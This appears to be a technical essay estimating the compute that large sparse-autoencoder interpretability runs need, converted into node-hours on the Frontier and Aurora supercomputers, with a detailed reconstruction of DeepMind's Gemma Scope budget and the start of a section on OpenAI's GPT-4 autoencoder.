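# The compute budgets of large sparse autoencoder runs, measured in node-hours on exascale supercomputers

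## What an autoencoder run costs and how to state it in node-hours

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with one very wide hidden layer. Interpretability researchers use it to study what happens inside a language model. For every token of text (a word or a piece of one), each layer of the model holds a list of several thousand numbers, called the activation. A person can rarely interpret a single number in that list, because the model spreads each concept over many of them. The SAE rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers can then examine each direction to find out what kind of text activates it.

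Since 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have trained autoencoders with a million or more hidden units on their own models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which describes DeepMind's openly released suite, names the high cost of training as a limit on this kind of research outside industry.

The US Department of Energy gives outside researchers time on some of the world's largest computers, including Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory. It awards this time in node-hours. A node is one of the roughly ten thousand near-identical computers that make up the machine, and a node-hour is the use of one node for one hour. The number of node-hours in an autoencoder run is its total floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) divided by the number of FLOP a node performs in an hour.

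### Encoder, latents and decoder

Write x for an activation of length n. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list f(x) of length M:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The M entries of this list are the latents, and M is the width of the autoencoder. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from them:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

W_enc is a matrix with M rows and n columns, and W_dec has n rows and M columns. The two b terms are offsets that are learned along with the matrices and are the same for every input. Each column of W_dec is one of the M directions, and the matching latent gives the amount of that direction in the activation.

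With M much larger than n, a network could rebuild x perfectly and teach nobody anything. Sparsity prevents this. The function σ sets most latents to zero, so that typically far fewer than n of them remain active for any one token. Developers have used several versions of σ. Early autoencoders set negative values to zero and paid a penalty for the total size of the rest; TopK autoencoders keep only the K largest latents; the JumpReLU version that Lieberum and colleagues use gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets it to zero below that. Their training procedure minimises a loss with two parts:

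loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The first part measures reconstruction error, and λ sets the penalty for each active latent. A larger λ gives a sparser description and a worse reconstruction.

The choice of σ hardly affects the compute a run needs. σ is applied to each latent about once per token, which takes a few times M operations, while multiplying by the two matrices takes several thousand times as many.

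### Two stages, two cost rules

A run has two stages. In activation extraction, the language model processes a large body of text and the program records the model's activations at one or more layers. In autoencoder training, the autoencoder learns to reconstruct those activations. The stages can run together, with activations passing directly from the language model to the autoencoder, or separately, with activations stored on disk in between. Lieberum and colleagues stored the activations on disk so that they could train many autoencoders on the same data.

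The cost of training follows from the size of the matrices. W_enc and W_dec hold Mn numbers each, and the offsets and thresholds add only about 2M + n more, so a dense autoencoder has about 2Mn parameters. Multiplying a matrix of Mn entries by a vector takes one multiplication and one addition per entry, or 2Mn FLOP. The forward pass, from x to x̂, does this once for each matrix and costs 4Mn. The backward pass then computes how the loss would change with each parameter. There every matrix takes part in two more multiplications of the same size: one produces the correction to its own entries, and one carries the error signal back to the layer before it. For two matrices that adds 8Mn. The total is

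training cost ≈ 12Mn FLOP per token = 6 × parameters × tokens

AI researchers commonly use the same factor of 6 for training language models, so autoencoder and language model runs can be compared directly. An autoencoder with a million latents on activations of length 4,000 has 8 billion parameters, and training it takes about as much compute per token as training an 8-billion-parameter language model.

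The rule slightly overcounts. The encoder's input is recorded data, which needs no gradient, so the program could skip one of the backward multiplications and reduce the count to 10Mn. In practice the saving may not appear, because Lieberum and colleagues subtract the decoder's offset from the activation before encoding it. That offset needs its own gradient, and ordinary automatic-differentiation software will do the full multiplication to compute it.

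A larger reduction in compute is possible in principle because most latents are zero. The encoder still has to compute all M latents to find the active ones, which takes 2Mn FLOP, but every later operation could skip the inactive ones. The total would then fall towards a sixth of the dense figure. However, skipping latents requires irregular memory access, which GPUs handle much less well than full matrix multiplication. The dense rule is therefore the safer basis for a budget, and it gives an upper estimate for code that exploits sparsity.

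Extraction needs only a forward pass through the language model, with no corrections to compute. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token:

extraction cost ≈ 2 FLOP per active parameter per token

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which add some computation for long texts. It also assumes that the program runs the whole model. A program that reads only from a middle layer can stop there and do about half the computation.

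Setting the two costs equal gives the width at which training overtakes extraction. With P for the number of active parameters, 12Mn = 2P, so

break-even width M* = P / 6n

A hypothetical model with 10 billion active parameters, 50 layers and activations of length 4,000 has a break-even width of 10^10 / 24,000, or about 417,000 latents. All figures for this model are estimates. Above that width, training the autoencoder takes more arithmetic than running the language model to extract activations. At a million latents, it takes 2.4 times as much.

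If a team trains K autoencoders of the same width on the same activations, for example with several values of λ, extraction happens once and training happens K times, so the break-even width falls to M*/K. The break-even width also rises with the size of the model, so a single autoencoder on a very large model has to be very wide before its training takes most of the compute. A standard transformer, the design behind current language models, has about 12n² parameters per layer, so with L layers the break-even width is about 2Ln. For the 50-layer model, that is about a hundred latents for each number in the activation, which agrees with the direct calculation.

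### What is in a node

Frontier has 9,856 compute nodes, according to the *Frontier User Guide* from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which operates the machine. Each node has one 64-core AMD processor and four AMD MI250X accelerator modules. Each module contains two chips, or dies, which software treats as separate GPUs, so a programmer sees eight GPUs per node. Each die has 64 GB of high-bandwidth memory with a peak bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, for a node total of 512 GB and a peak of 12.8 TB/s.

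The links between the parts are much slower. The processor and a die exchange data at up to 36 GB/s in each direction, dies exchange data with each other at 50 to 200 GB/s depending on their position, and the whole node connects to the rest of the machine at 100 GB/s. These speeds matter for wide autoencoders, which may not fit on one die. The 8 billion parameters of the million-latent example take 32 GB as 32-bit numbers. Adam, the usual training algorithm, normally keeps two running averages per parameter, which brings the total to 96 GB, not counting activations.

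A die's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) depends on the number format. Scientific simulation mostly uses FP64, which has 64 bits per number and about sixteen decimal digits of precision. FP32 has half the bits and about seven digits. BF16, common in AI, has 16 bits and covers the same range of magnitudes as FP32, but with only two or three digits. FP16, an older 16-bit format, covers a narrower range. OLCF recommends BF16 over FP16 for machine learning because the MI250X rounds the smallest FP16 values to zero, which stops some models from learning.

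The speed also depends on which circuits do the arithmetic. Vector units apply one operation to a row of numbers at a time, and matrix cores multiply small blocks of numbers in hardware. Nearly all the arithmetic in autoencoders and language models is matrix multiplication, so the matrix peaks are the relevant ones. *AMD Instinct MI200 Series Accelerator and Node Architectures*, by the AMD engineers Smith and James (2022), lists matrix peaks of 95.7 trillion FLOP/s (TFLOP/s) in both FP64 and FP32, and 383 TFLOP/s in BF16, for each of a node's four modules.

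Frontier's GPUs have the same peak matrix speed in FP64 and FP32, which is unusual for a GPU. Moving a program from FP64 to FP32 on Frontier therefore halves its memory traffic but does not raise its peak matrix speed. The fourfold increase in peak speed requires 16-bit numbers.

*Aurora* (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, 2025) describes a node of the Aurora supercomputer as having two Intel processors and six Intel Max 1550 GPUs, each of which can do 32,768 FP64 or FP32 operations per clock tick at up to 1.6 GHz. That would be 52 TFLOP/s per GPU. But the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora Machine Overview* lists only 448 of the 512 vector engines in each half of the GPU as active, which lowers the figure to about 46 TFLOP/s per GPU, or about 275 per node. Allen and colleagues report 145 TFLOP/s per node on the Linpack benchmark, a test of FP64 linear algebra.

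The GPU's matrix engines handle low-precision arithmetic. Each is 4,096 bits wide, so it can hold 256 BF16 numbers. If every number goes through a multiplication and an addition per clock cycle, and seven in eight engines are active, I estimate the node's BF16 peak at about 4,400 TFLOP/s. Lockwood, whose website collects specifications of supercomputer hardware, lists a measured BF16 rate of 273 TFLOP/s from a pre-production version of Aurora. His FP64 figure of 17 TFLOP/s fits half a GPU much better than a whole one. If the BF16 rate is also for half a GPU, a node would reach about 3,300 TFLOP/s in BF16.

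| Per node | Frontier | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 4 modules, 8 dies | 6 GPUs, 12 halves |
| GPU memory | 512 GB | 768 GB |
| Memory bandwidth, peak | 12.8 TB/s | about 19.7 TB/s |
| FP64 vector peak | 191 TFLOP/s | about 275 TFLOP/s (estimate) |
| FP64 matrix peak | 383 TFLOP/s | none: vector units do FP64 |
| FP32 peak | 383 TFLOP/s (matrix) | about 275 TFLOP/s (vector, estimate) |
| BF16 matrix peak | 1,532 TFLOP/s | about 4,400 TFLOP/s (estimate) |
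| Nodes in the machine | 9,856 | 10,624 |

El Capitan, the Department of Energy's third exascale machine, is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Each node has four AMD MI300A processors, and each processor combines a CPU and GPU in one package with 128 GB of high-bandwidth memory.

### When memory sets the speed

No program reaches the peak. The share of the peak that a program achieves is its utilisation. Memory is one of the main causes of low utilisation, because a GPU has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and it can do arithmetic far faster than it can fetch.

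A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP it does per byte moved to or from memory. A chip's machine balance is its peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. For one Frontier die, the balance is about 15 FLOP per byte for the FP64 vector units, 30 for FP32 matrix work and 120 for BF16 matrix work. A program whose intensity is below the balance is memory-bound, and its maximum speed is its intensity multiplied by the memory bandwidth.

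For example, computing A = B + sC on long lists of FP64 numbers, where s is a constant, takes two FLOP for every three 8-byte numbers moved. That is an intensity of 1/12 FLOP per byte, so a Frontier die cannot exceed about 0.13 TFLOP/s on this operation, or 0.6% of its vector peak.

Papatheodore (2023), in *Frontier/Crusher Node Performance*, measured 77 to 86% of peak memory bandwidth for this and similar operations on Frontier's GPUs. The lower bandwidth raises the balance for FP32 matrix work in real programs above its nominal value, to about 35 to 39 FLOP per byte.

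Matrix multiplication can have a far higher arithmetic intensity, because a program can fetch a block of weights once and use it for every activation in a batch. Lieberum and colleagues observed that bigger batches raised the arithmetic intensity of their larger autoencoders by cutting transfers between the chip and its main memory. A conversion from FLOP to node-hours that assumes a utilisation of tens of percent depends on this higher intensity.

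### From FLOP to node-hours

A Frontier node's faster rate is its BF16 matrix peak of 1,532 TFLOP/s, or 1.53 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Over 3,600 seconds, that gives 5.5 × 10^18 FLOP per node-hour at full speed. At 50% utilisation, a node-hour provides 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP.

The slower rate assumes FP32 and 20% utilisation. The peak of 383 TFLOP/s gives 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, and 20% of that is 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP.

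Both utilisations are assumptions. The 50% has some support, since Lieberum and colleagues report 50.8% for one of their training configurations, though on Google's TPU chips. The 20% is not based on a measurement; it allows for code written for other hardware and moved to AMD's GPUs without much tuning. Papatheodore found that test programs can reach most of an MI250X's FP64 peak, so the losses are more likely to come from data loading, communication between dies and parameter updates than from the multiplication itself.

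The two rates differ by a factor of ten. The number format accounts for a factor of 4 and utilisation for the remaining factor of 2.5. The table shows the node-hours for a run of 10^21 FLOP at each rate.

| Number format | Utilisation | FLOP per Frontier node-hour | Node-hours for 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 50% | 2.8 × 10^18 | 360 |
| BF16 | 20% | 1.1 × 10^18 | 910 |
| FP32 | 50% | 6.9 × 10^17 | 1,450 |
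| FP32 | 20% | 2.8 × 10^17 | 3,600 |

The first and last rows mark the ends of the conversion range. All of these figures are estimates, and a program limited by memory could fall well below the bottom row.

Extraction and training can run at different speeds within the band. Language models generally run well in BF16, which puts extraction near the fast end. Training speed is less certain. Lieberum and colleagues used 32-bit precision throughout, and a team that did the same on Frontier would lose the whole fourfold advantage of the 16-bit matrix peak. A difference in speed between the stages also changes the break-even width. If extraction runs at the fast rate and training at the slow one, training starts to take more node-hours than extraction at a tenth of the width given earlier, or about 42,000 latents for the invented model.

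On Aurora the same assumptions give a wider range, from about 2.0 × 10^17 to 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP per node-hour. An Aurora node-hour would equal nearly three Frontier node-hours for a program in BF16 and about 0.7 for one in FP32. A budget in node-hours therefore has to name the machine.

### The size of an award

Suppose a team trains one autoencoder with a million latents on 8 billion tokens from the invented model. Extraction takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP per token and training takes 4.8 × 10^10. The full run therefore takes 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP for extraction and 3.8 × 10^20 for training, or 5.4 × 10^20 in total. That is between about 190 and 1,900 Frontier node-hours, or about 1,400 if extraction runs at the fast rate and training at the slow one.

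This covers a single successful run. Failed runs, trials of different settings and autoencoders trained at other values of λ add to the total, and in a research project they may well use more node-hours than the final run.

On the whole of Frontier, the example would occupy the machine for between one and twelve minutes. (An Oak Ridge record, OLCF's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer*, gives about 9,400 nodes in place of the user guide's 9,856, a difference of 5% that no estimate here is fine enough to notice.)

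A more useful yardstick is the time a research project can get. Outside scientists mainly get time through the Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment (INCITE) programme, which distributes up to 60% of the available time on Frontier and Aurora. In the call for 2026, OLCF (2025) put typical awards at 500,000 to 1,000,000 node-hours on either machine. Actual awards vary somewhat more. INCITE (2026) lists 250,000 Frontier node-hours for a project on fission and fusion reactors and 1,000,000 for one on the physics of quarks, and OLCF (2026) reports 1,228,800 for a study of a protein on the surface of HIV. In the call for 2027, expected awards are 500,000 to 2 million node-hours.

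An award of 500,000 node-hours equals about 51 hours on the entire machine. Using the conversion band, that is between 1.4 × 10^23 and 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for about 260 to 2,600 runs like the one in the example.

INCITE also advises that requests below 20% of the average award, without a strong case for needing a leadership-class machine, may belong in smaller programmes such as Director's Discretionary allocations, which accept applications at any time. If 500,000 node-hours is taken as the average, this informal minimum is 100,000. To reach it, an autoencoder project would have to plan for between 2.8 × 10^22 and 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, at least fifty times the FLOP of the million-latent run.

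## Gemma Scope on Gemma 2

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is within the range needed for an INCITE request. It has the fullest public record of resource use of any autoencoder project. Lieberum and colleagues published the width and token count of every group of autoencoders, the chips they used, the time per training step and the size of the data on disk. These figures are enough to reconstruct the budget from the individual runs and compare it with the team's announced total.

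### What the team trained

Gemma 2 is a family of open language models from Google DeepMind, with versions of roughly 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. Gemma Scope trained autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after both blocks, at all 26 layers of the 2B model (78 sites) and all 42 layers of the 9B model (126 sites). On the 27B model, it covered only the residual stream at three layers.

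The activation length, n, depends on the model and the site. According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024), the residual stream has 2,304 numbers per token in the 2B model, 3,584 in the 9B model and 4,608 in the 27B model. MLP outputs have the same lengths. At the attention site, the activation is the outputs of all the attention heads joined into one list, which has 2,048 numbers in the 2B model and 4,096 in the 9B model.

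The standard widths were 16,384 and 65,536 latents for the 2B model, and 16,384 and 131,072 for the 9B model. At one middle layer of each model, the team trained autoencoders at every power of two from 16,384 to 524,288 to let researchers study how latents change with width. It also trained autoencoders with about a million latents at three layers of each model. The narrowest autoencoders saw 4 billion tokens, the million-latent ones 16 billion, and all others 8 billion. The suite also includes a smaller set of autoencoders on DeepMind's instruction-tuned 9B model and a smaller set of transcoders on the 2B model. A transcoder has the same shape as an autoencoder but predicts the output of an MLP from its input.

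The team trained several autoencoders with different sparsity penalties λ for each combination of site and width, so the suite is counted in two ways. It has more than 400 autoencoders if each combination counts once, and over 2,000 if every value of λ counts. The other headline figures, more than 30 million latents and hundreds of billions of parameters, match the smaller count, since one autoencoder per combination gives an estimated 34 million latents and 224 billion parameters. The compute total matches the larger count, as the sum over individual runs below shows, so dividing it by 400 overstates the compute per autoencoder about fivefold.

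The text came from the same distribution as the training data of the first Gemma models. Lieberum and colleagues ran the language models on sequences of 1,024 tokens, dropped the activations for start, end and padding tokens, and shuffled the rest in buckets of about a million. Each training step used a batch of 4,096 activations, so a run over 8 billion tokens took about 1.95 million steps.

Most runs used TPU v3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors, in groups of eight. Some runs, especially the widest, used the newer TPU v5p in groups of four or sixteen.

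Lieberum and colleagues used data parallelism for the narrowest autoencoders, with 16,384 latents, and tensor parallelism for all wider ones. Under data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the autoencoder, processes its own share of the batch, and then combines its gradients with those of the other chips. For a 131K-wide autoencoder on the 9B residual stream, those gradients come to an estimated 3.8 GB per step. Under tensor parallelism, every chip holds a share of the latents and processes the whole batch, and the chips mainly have to add up their partial reconstructions, an estimated 59 MB per step. At 16,384 latents, copying activations from the host computer to the chips takes longer than the arithmetic of a step, and data parallelism reduces the copying because each chip receives only its part of the batch.

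### The two published totals

Lieberum and colleagues put Gemma Scope's compute at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute in their paper, and at about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's in the announcement on DeepMind's website. The Gemma 2 9B total excludes the compute used to generate that model's distillation labels.

For GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) lists 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. This is the product of 174.6 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens and the usual factor of 6. It excludes the attention operation, which typically adds less than 10%. A fifth of the listed total is 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

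The same rule applies to Gemma 2 9B. *Gemma 2* gives 8 trillion training tokens, 8.32 billion parameters in the layers and 0.92 billion in the embedding table, which holds one vector for each word or word piece in the vocabulary. Looking up a token's vector takes almost no arithmetic, but Gemma 2 uses the same table again at the output, where it multiplies the last activation by all 256,000 vectors to predict the next token. That multiplication takes as much compute per parameter as any other, so the table belongs in the count.

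| Base figure | Training compute | Share | Gemma Scope's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | over 20% | over 6.3 × 10^22 |
| Gemma 2 9B, with embedding table | 4.4 × 10^23 (estimate) | about 15% | 6.7 × 10^22 (estimate) |
| Gemma 2 9B, without embedding table | 4.0 × 10^23 (estimate) | about 15% | 6.0 × 10^22 (estimate) |

The two statements agree if the team included the embedding table, which gives 6.7 × 10^22, or 21% of GPT-3's compute. Without the table, even 15.5% of Gemma 2 9B's compute would be just under a fifth of GPT-3's. The conversions below use 6.3 × 10^22, which may be a few percent low.

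The 15% figure leaves out the compute used to produce the distillation labels. DeepMind trained the 9B model to match the next-token probabilities of a larger model, the teacher, which had to process the same 8 trillion tokens. If the teacher was the 27B model, as a remark in *Gemma 2* suggests, its forward passes took about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as the 9B model's own training. Including them would lower Gemma Scope's share from 15% to between 7 and 8%.

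### Checking the cost rule against a real step

The rule of 12Mn FLOP per token comes from counting matrix multiplications. It can be tested against one measurement reported by Lieberum and colleagues, in which eight TPU v3 chips processed one batch for a 131K-wide autoencoder in 45 milliseconds, at about 50.8% utilisation.

They do not name the site. For the residual stream or an MLP output of the 9B model, n is 3,584, and the calculation runs as follows:

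12 × 131,072 × 3,584 = 5.6 × 10^9 FLOP per token

5.6 × 10^9 × 4,096 tokens = 2.3 × 10^13 FLOP per step

2.3 × 10^13 / 0.045 s = 5.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s

Google Cloud's *TPU v3* lists a peak of 123 TFLOP/s per chip in BF16, or 984 TFLOP/s for eight chips. The step therefore reached 52% of that peak, compared with the reported 50.8%.

Rounding in the 45 milliseconds explains only part of the gap, because a step of 45.5 milliseconds would still give 51.6%. The result is equally close, at 49.7%, if the software skipped the unneeded backward multiplication, which lowers the rule to 10Mn, and the site was an attention output with n = 4,096. The measurement therefore supports the rule to within a few percent but is consistent with a factor of either 12 or 10. A factor of 10 would lower every training compute estimate in this section by a sixth.

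The test also shows that "8 chips" means eight chips rather than eight cores. Google names its TPU v3 configurations by the number of cores, and each chip has two, so a "v3-8" has only four chips, which would have needed to run at 104% utilisation.

A run over 8 billion tokens has 1.95 million steps, which take just over 24 hours at 45 milliseconds each. One 131K-wide autoencoder therefore occupied eight chips for about a day, or 195 chip-hours. If all of Gemma Scope had run on TPU v3 chips at the same utilisation, it would have taken about 280,000 chip-hours, or eleven days on a full pod of 1,024 chips. The narrowest autoencoders, where data transfer took up more of the time, probably ran less efficiently.

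### What "32-bit precision" meant on a TPU

Lieberum and colleagues report using 32-bit precision. A team doing the same on Frontier would lose the faster BF16 rate, so the node-hour estimate depends on whether DeepMind's chips actually multiplied 32-bit numbers.

The Gemma Scope training runs almost certainly did not multiply matrices in FP32. Google Cloud's *Improve your model's performance with bfloat16* explains that TPUs by default convert the inputs of a matrix multiplication to BF16 and add up the products in FP32. The compiler inserts the conversion automatically, so a program can store everything as FP32 and still multiply in BF16.

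A programmer can ask a TPU for more precision, but the arithmetic is then slower. According to *Control MXU Floating Point Precision* (Ho, 2025), the chip splits each number into a high part and one or two lower parts, multiplies the parts separately and adds the results. Three multiplications roughly double the precision of BF16, and six come close to FP32. A TPU v3 chip could do at most about 41 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic with three multiplications and about 20 with six. The measured step ran at about 64 TFLOP/s per chip, which is possible only with a single BF16 multiplication.

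A comparable program on Frontier would store weights and activations as FP32 and multiply in BF16, which would put its arithmetic at the fast end of the conversion band. Multiplying in FP32 instead would be more precise than what DeepMind did, but would take up to four times as many node-hours.

The utilisation should also carry over as far as memory bandwidth is concerned. A TPU v3 chip has a memory bandwidth of 900 GB/s, which gives a machine balance of about 137 FLOP per byte, slightly above the 120 of a Frontier die in BF16. A TPU measurement cannot show the effects of communication between dies or the quality of AMD's software.

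### Adding up the individual runs

Applying the rule to the list of widths, sites and token counts gives an independent estimate of the total. The table counts one autoencoder, at a single value of λ, for each combination of site and width. All FLOP figures are estimates based on 12Mn FLOPs per token.

| Group | Autoencoders | Tokens each | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, all sites, 16K wide | 78 | 4 billion | 0.14 × 10^21 |
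| 2B, transcoders, 16K wide | 26 | 4 billion | 0.05 × 10^21 |
| 2B, all sites, 65K wide | 78 | 8 billion | 1.09 × 10^21 |
| 2B, layer 12, four other widths | 4 | 8 billion | 0.21 × 10^21 |
| 2B, three layers, 1M wide | 3 | 16 billion | 1.39 × 10^21 |
| 9B, all sites, 16K wide | 126 | 4 billion | 0.37 × 10^21 |
| 9B, all sites, 131K wide | 126 | 8 billion | 5.95 × 10^21 |
| 9B, layer 20, four other widths | 4 | 8 billion | 0.30 × 10^21 |
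| 9B, three layers, 1M wide | 3 | 16 billion | 2.16 × 10^21 |
| 27B, three layers, 131K wide | 3 | 8 billion | 0.17 × 10^21 |
| 9B instruction-tuned, three layers, 16K and 131K wide | 6 | 4 or 8 billion | 0.14 × 10^21 |
| **Total** | **457** | | **12.0 × 10^21** |

The 131K-wide autoencoders on the 9B model used half of the compute. The six autoencoders with a million latents used another 30%, although they make up little more than 1% of the networks. The 230 networks with 16,384 latents on the base models used less than 5% in total. A team with a small compute budget could therefore cover every layer at the narrowest width, but would have to choose carefully where to train wider autoencoders.

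The sum of 1.2 × 10^22 is only a fifth of the published total because it leaves out the repeated runs at other values of λ. DeepMind's public file repositories show the number of runs at a few sites. *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res*, which holds the residual-stream autoencoders for the 9B model, has six at layer 36 with 131K latents, averaging 10 to 180 active latents per token. *gemma-scope-9b-it-res*, for the instruction-tuned model, has five at layer 20. For the attention output of layer 9, *gemma-scope-9b-pt-att* shows only a combined size of 28.5 GB for the two widths, which is almost exactly the size of six autoencoders with 131K latents and five with 16K.

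Five values of λ at every site would make 2,155 autoencoders, plus the transcoders, which agrees with "over 2,000". The compute summed over runs would then be 6.0 × 10^22 FLOP. Six values at every site would give 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and six for the 131K-wide autoencoders on the 9B base model with five for all other groups would give 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. All three sums are within about 15% of the 6.3 to 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP implied by the published figures.

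The agreement is so close that it leaves little compute for failed and discarded runs, though there certainly were some. According to a note in the history of the 9B residual-stream repository, DeepMind removed autoencoders trained at learning rates other than the published 7 × 10^-5. Lieberum and colleagues also mention sweeps over JumpReLU threshold settings across several layers and sites. Either these trials used little compute, or the published total leaves some of them out. A team planning a similar project should treat 6.3 × 10^22 as the compute for the final runs and budget for trials separately.

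### Gemma Scope in Frontier node-hours

Across the conversion band, 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP equals about 23,000 to 230,000 Frontier node-hours, or 2.3 to 23 hours on the whole machine.

| Run | FLOP | Frontier node-hours (estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| One autoencoder, 9B residual stream, 131K wide, 8 billion tokens | 4.5 × 10^19 | 16 to 160 |
| One autoencoder, 9B residual stream, 1M wide, 16 billion tokens | 7.2 × 10^20 | 260 to 2,600 |
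| All of Gemma Scope | 6.3 × 10^22 | 23,000 to 230,000 |

Gemma Scope, the largest suite published for an open model at the time, would use between 5 and 46% of a 500,000-node-hour INCITE award. The number format would determine which programme a team could apply to. In BF16, the project would stay well below the informal minimum of 100,000 node-hours even at 20% utilisation, so it would fit a smaller allocation. In FP32 at the same utilisation, it would need more than twice that minimum.

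One Frontier node would train a single 131K-wide autoencoder in 16 hours at the fast rate, so a university group with its own GPUs has no reason to use Frontier for it. The 16-hour estimate is consistent with the day that eight TPU v3 chips took, since a node has about 1.5 times their combined peak performance.

### Spreading the cost of extraction

These totals cover training, but for a single autoencoder, extraction takes more compute. A forward pass through all the layers of Gemma 2 9B takes 1.7 × 10^10 FLOP per token (2 × 8.32 × 10^9), about three times the 5.6 × 10^9 needed to train a 131K-wide autoencoder on the residual stream. If the program stops at layer 20, halfway through the model, extraction still takes about one and a half times as much compute as training. With a full forward pass, training and extraction take equal compute at a width of about 387,000 latents.

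One pass through the model produces the activations of all 126 sites. With five values of λ at each site, 630 autoencoders of 131K latents can train on the same 8 billion tokens. Extraction takes 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 2 × 10^17 per autoencoder, which is less than half a percent of the compute needed to train one. This sharing lowers the break-even width, at which training and extraction take equal compute, to about 600 latents, fewer than the activation has dimensions.

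An upper estimate for extraction across the whole suite assumes one full pass per token, with 16 billion tokens through the 2B and 9B models and 8 billion each through the 27B and instruction-tuned 9B models. The total is 8.8 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1.4% of the published total, so it makes little difference whether the published figure includes extraction.

Nearly half of this small amount comes from the 27B model, where the team used only three sites. Assuming five values of λ, extraction for that model took about half as much compute as training. A large model with few autoencoders benefits little from sharing extraction among them, however large the rest of the project is.

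Extraction would have taken more compute than training if the autoencoders had not shared passes through the 9B model. With a separate pass for each of the 630 autoencoders, stopped at the layer it needed, extraction would have taken about 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Training the same autoencoders took about 3.0 × 10^22 FLOP.

### Why the team stored 20 PiB

To share activations on this scale, Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes (PiB, 2^50 bytes each) of them to hard drives.

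Activations are stored as 32-bit values, so one activation of the 9B residual stream takes 3,584 × 4 = 14,336 bytes, and 8 billion of them take 104 tebibytes (TiB), close to the roughly 100 TiB per site that the team reports. The same calculation for all sites and layers of the 2B and 9B models gives 18 PiB, compared with the reported figure of about 17 PiB. The extra tokens for the million-latent autoencoders, the 27B model and the instruction-tuned model add an estimated 1.2 PiB, and the team also kept what it calls a generous buffer of additional tokens.

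Lieberum and colleagues justify storing activations by its cost. They calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. They expect this to hold in general, though the exact ratio depends on the model and the infrastructure. Limited disk space, slow disks, or knowing the exact training settings in advance would favour generating activations on the fly. But they wanted to vary the sparsity penalty independently of the other settings and to retrain autoencoders at any time.

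The cost argument for storing activations holds when someone returns to train one more autoencoder on one site, because recomputing them would take a new pass through half the model or more for a single run. A team that trains all the autoencoders at once can share one pass among them. For the 9B model, that pass takes only about 50 to 500 Frontier node-hours, while storing the activations from all 126 sites would take 13 PiB, over a hundred times the storage for a single site. If the tenfold advantage refers to one site, it would probably disappear or reverse for the full set.

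Training all 630 autoencoders at once is feasible on a machine like Frontier. They have about 620 billion parameters, which take up 7.4 TB with Adam's two running averages. That would fill the GPU memory of 15 nodes, leaving no room for activations. But the team would have to fix all its settings before the start, the autoencoders would all have to train at the same pace, and correcting a bad choice of λ would require running the language model again.

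Moving the activations is a problem with either method. One Frontier node running the 9B model at 50% of its BF16 peak would process about 46,000 tokens per second. Each token produces 1.9 MB of activations across all sites, so the node would have to send out 87 GB/s, close to the 100 GB/s limit of its connection to the rest of the machine.

### Reading the activations back

Training an autoencoder on the 9B residual stream requires 3,584 numbers per token, while training a language model requires only one integer per token. The autoencoder's training step is also short. Lieberum and colleagues found that a single autoencoder needs more than 1 GiB/s of disk reads to avoid waiting for data. Their step time of 45 milliseconds is consistent with this, since reading a 56 MiB batch of 4,096 activations at each step requires 1.2 GiB/s.

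Five autoencoders with different values of λ would need to read five times as much data if each read its own copy. The team therefore put servers between the disks and the training jobs. Each server reads its own slice of the data for one site and keeps some batches in memory, replacing the oldest as it reads more. All the training jobs for that site request batches from these servers. Jobs run at different speeds, because wider autoencoders take longer and some jobs crash, so every job records which batches it has used. When one falls behind, the servers can go through the data again to supply what it missed.

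As a result, two autoencoders that differ only in λ may not have trained on exactly the same activations, or in the same order. The team accepted this for efficiency.

On Frontier, read speed would limit how much adding nodes could speed up the project. A node training a 131K-wide autoencoder at the fast rate processes about 136,000 activations per second, or 1.9 GB/s. If every node did this with its own data, the machine would read 19 TB/s, equivalent to the whole 20 PiB archive in about 20 minutes. The 2.3-hour figure for the full machine therefore covers only the arithmetic. On 100 nodes, the same work would take about ten days and need around 0.2 TB/s, or less if jobs shared their reads as DeepMind's did.

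Storing activations in BF16 would halve both the size of the archive and the required reading speed. Lieberum and colleagues tested BF16 only after training, when they ran the autoencoders and the language model in it and found a negligible difference in quality. They list as an open problem how far precision can be reduced during training.

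## OpenAI's 16-million-latent autoencoder on GPT-4

OpenAI's largest published run produced a single autoencoder, whereas Gemma Scope spread its compute over more than 2,000. In June 2024, OpenAI announced in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* that it had broken GPT-4's activations down into 16 million patterns, many of them interpretable. The encoder alone took an estimated 1 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP, between a sixth and a third of the compute of all of Gemma Scope. That is roughly 4,000 to 80,000 Frontier node-hours. The conversion from FLOP to node-hours accounts for a factor of ten in this range, and the unpublished length of GPT-4's activation vectors accounts for a factor of two.

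### What OpenAI disclosed

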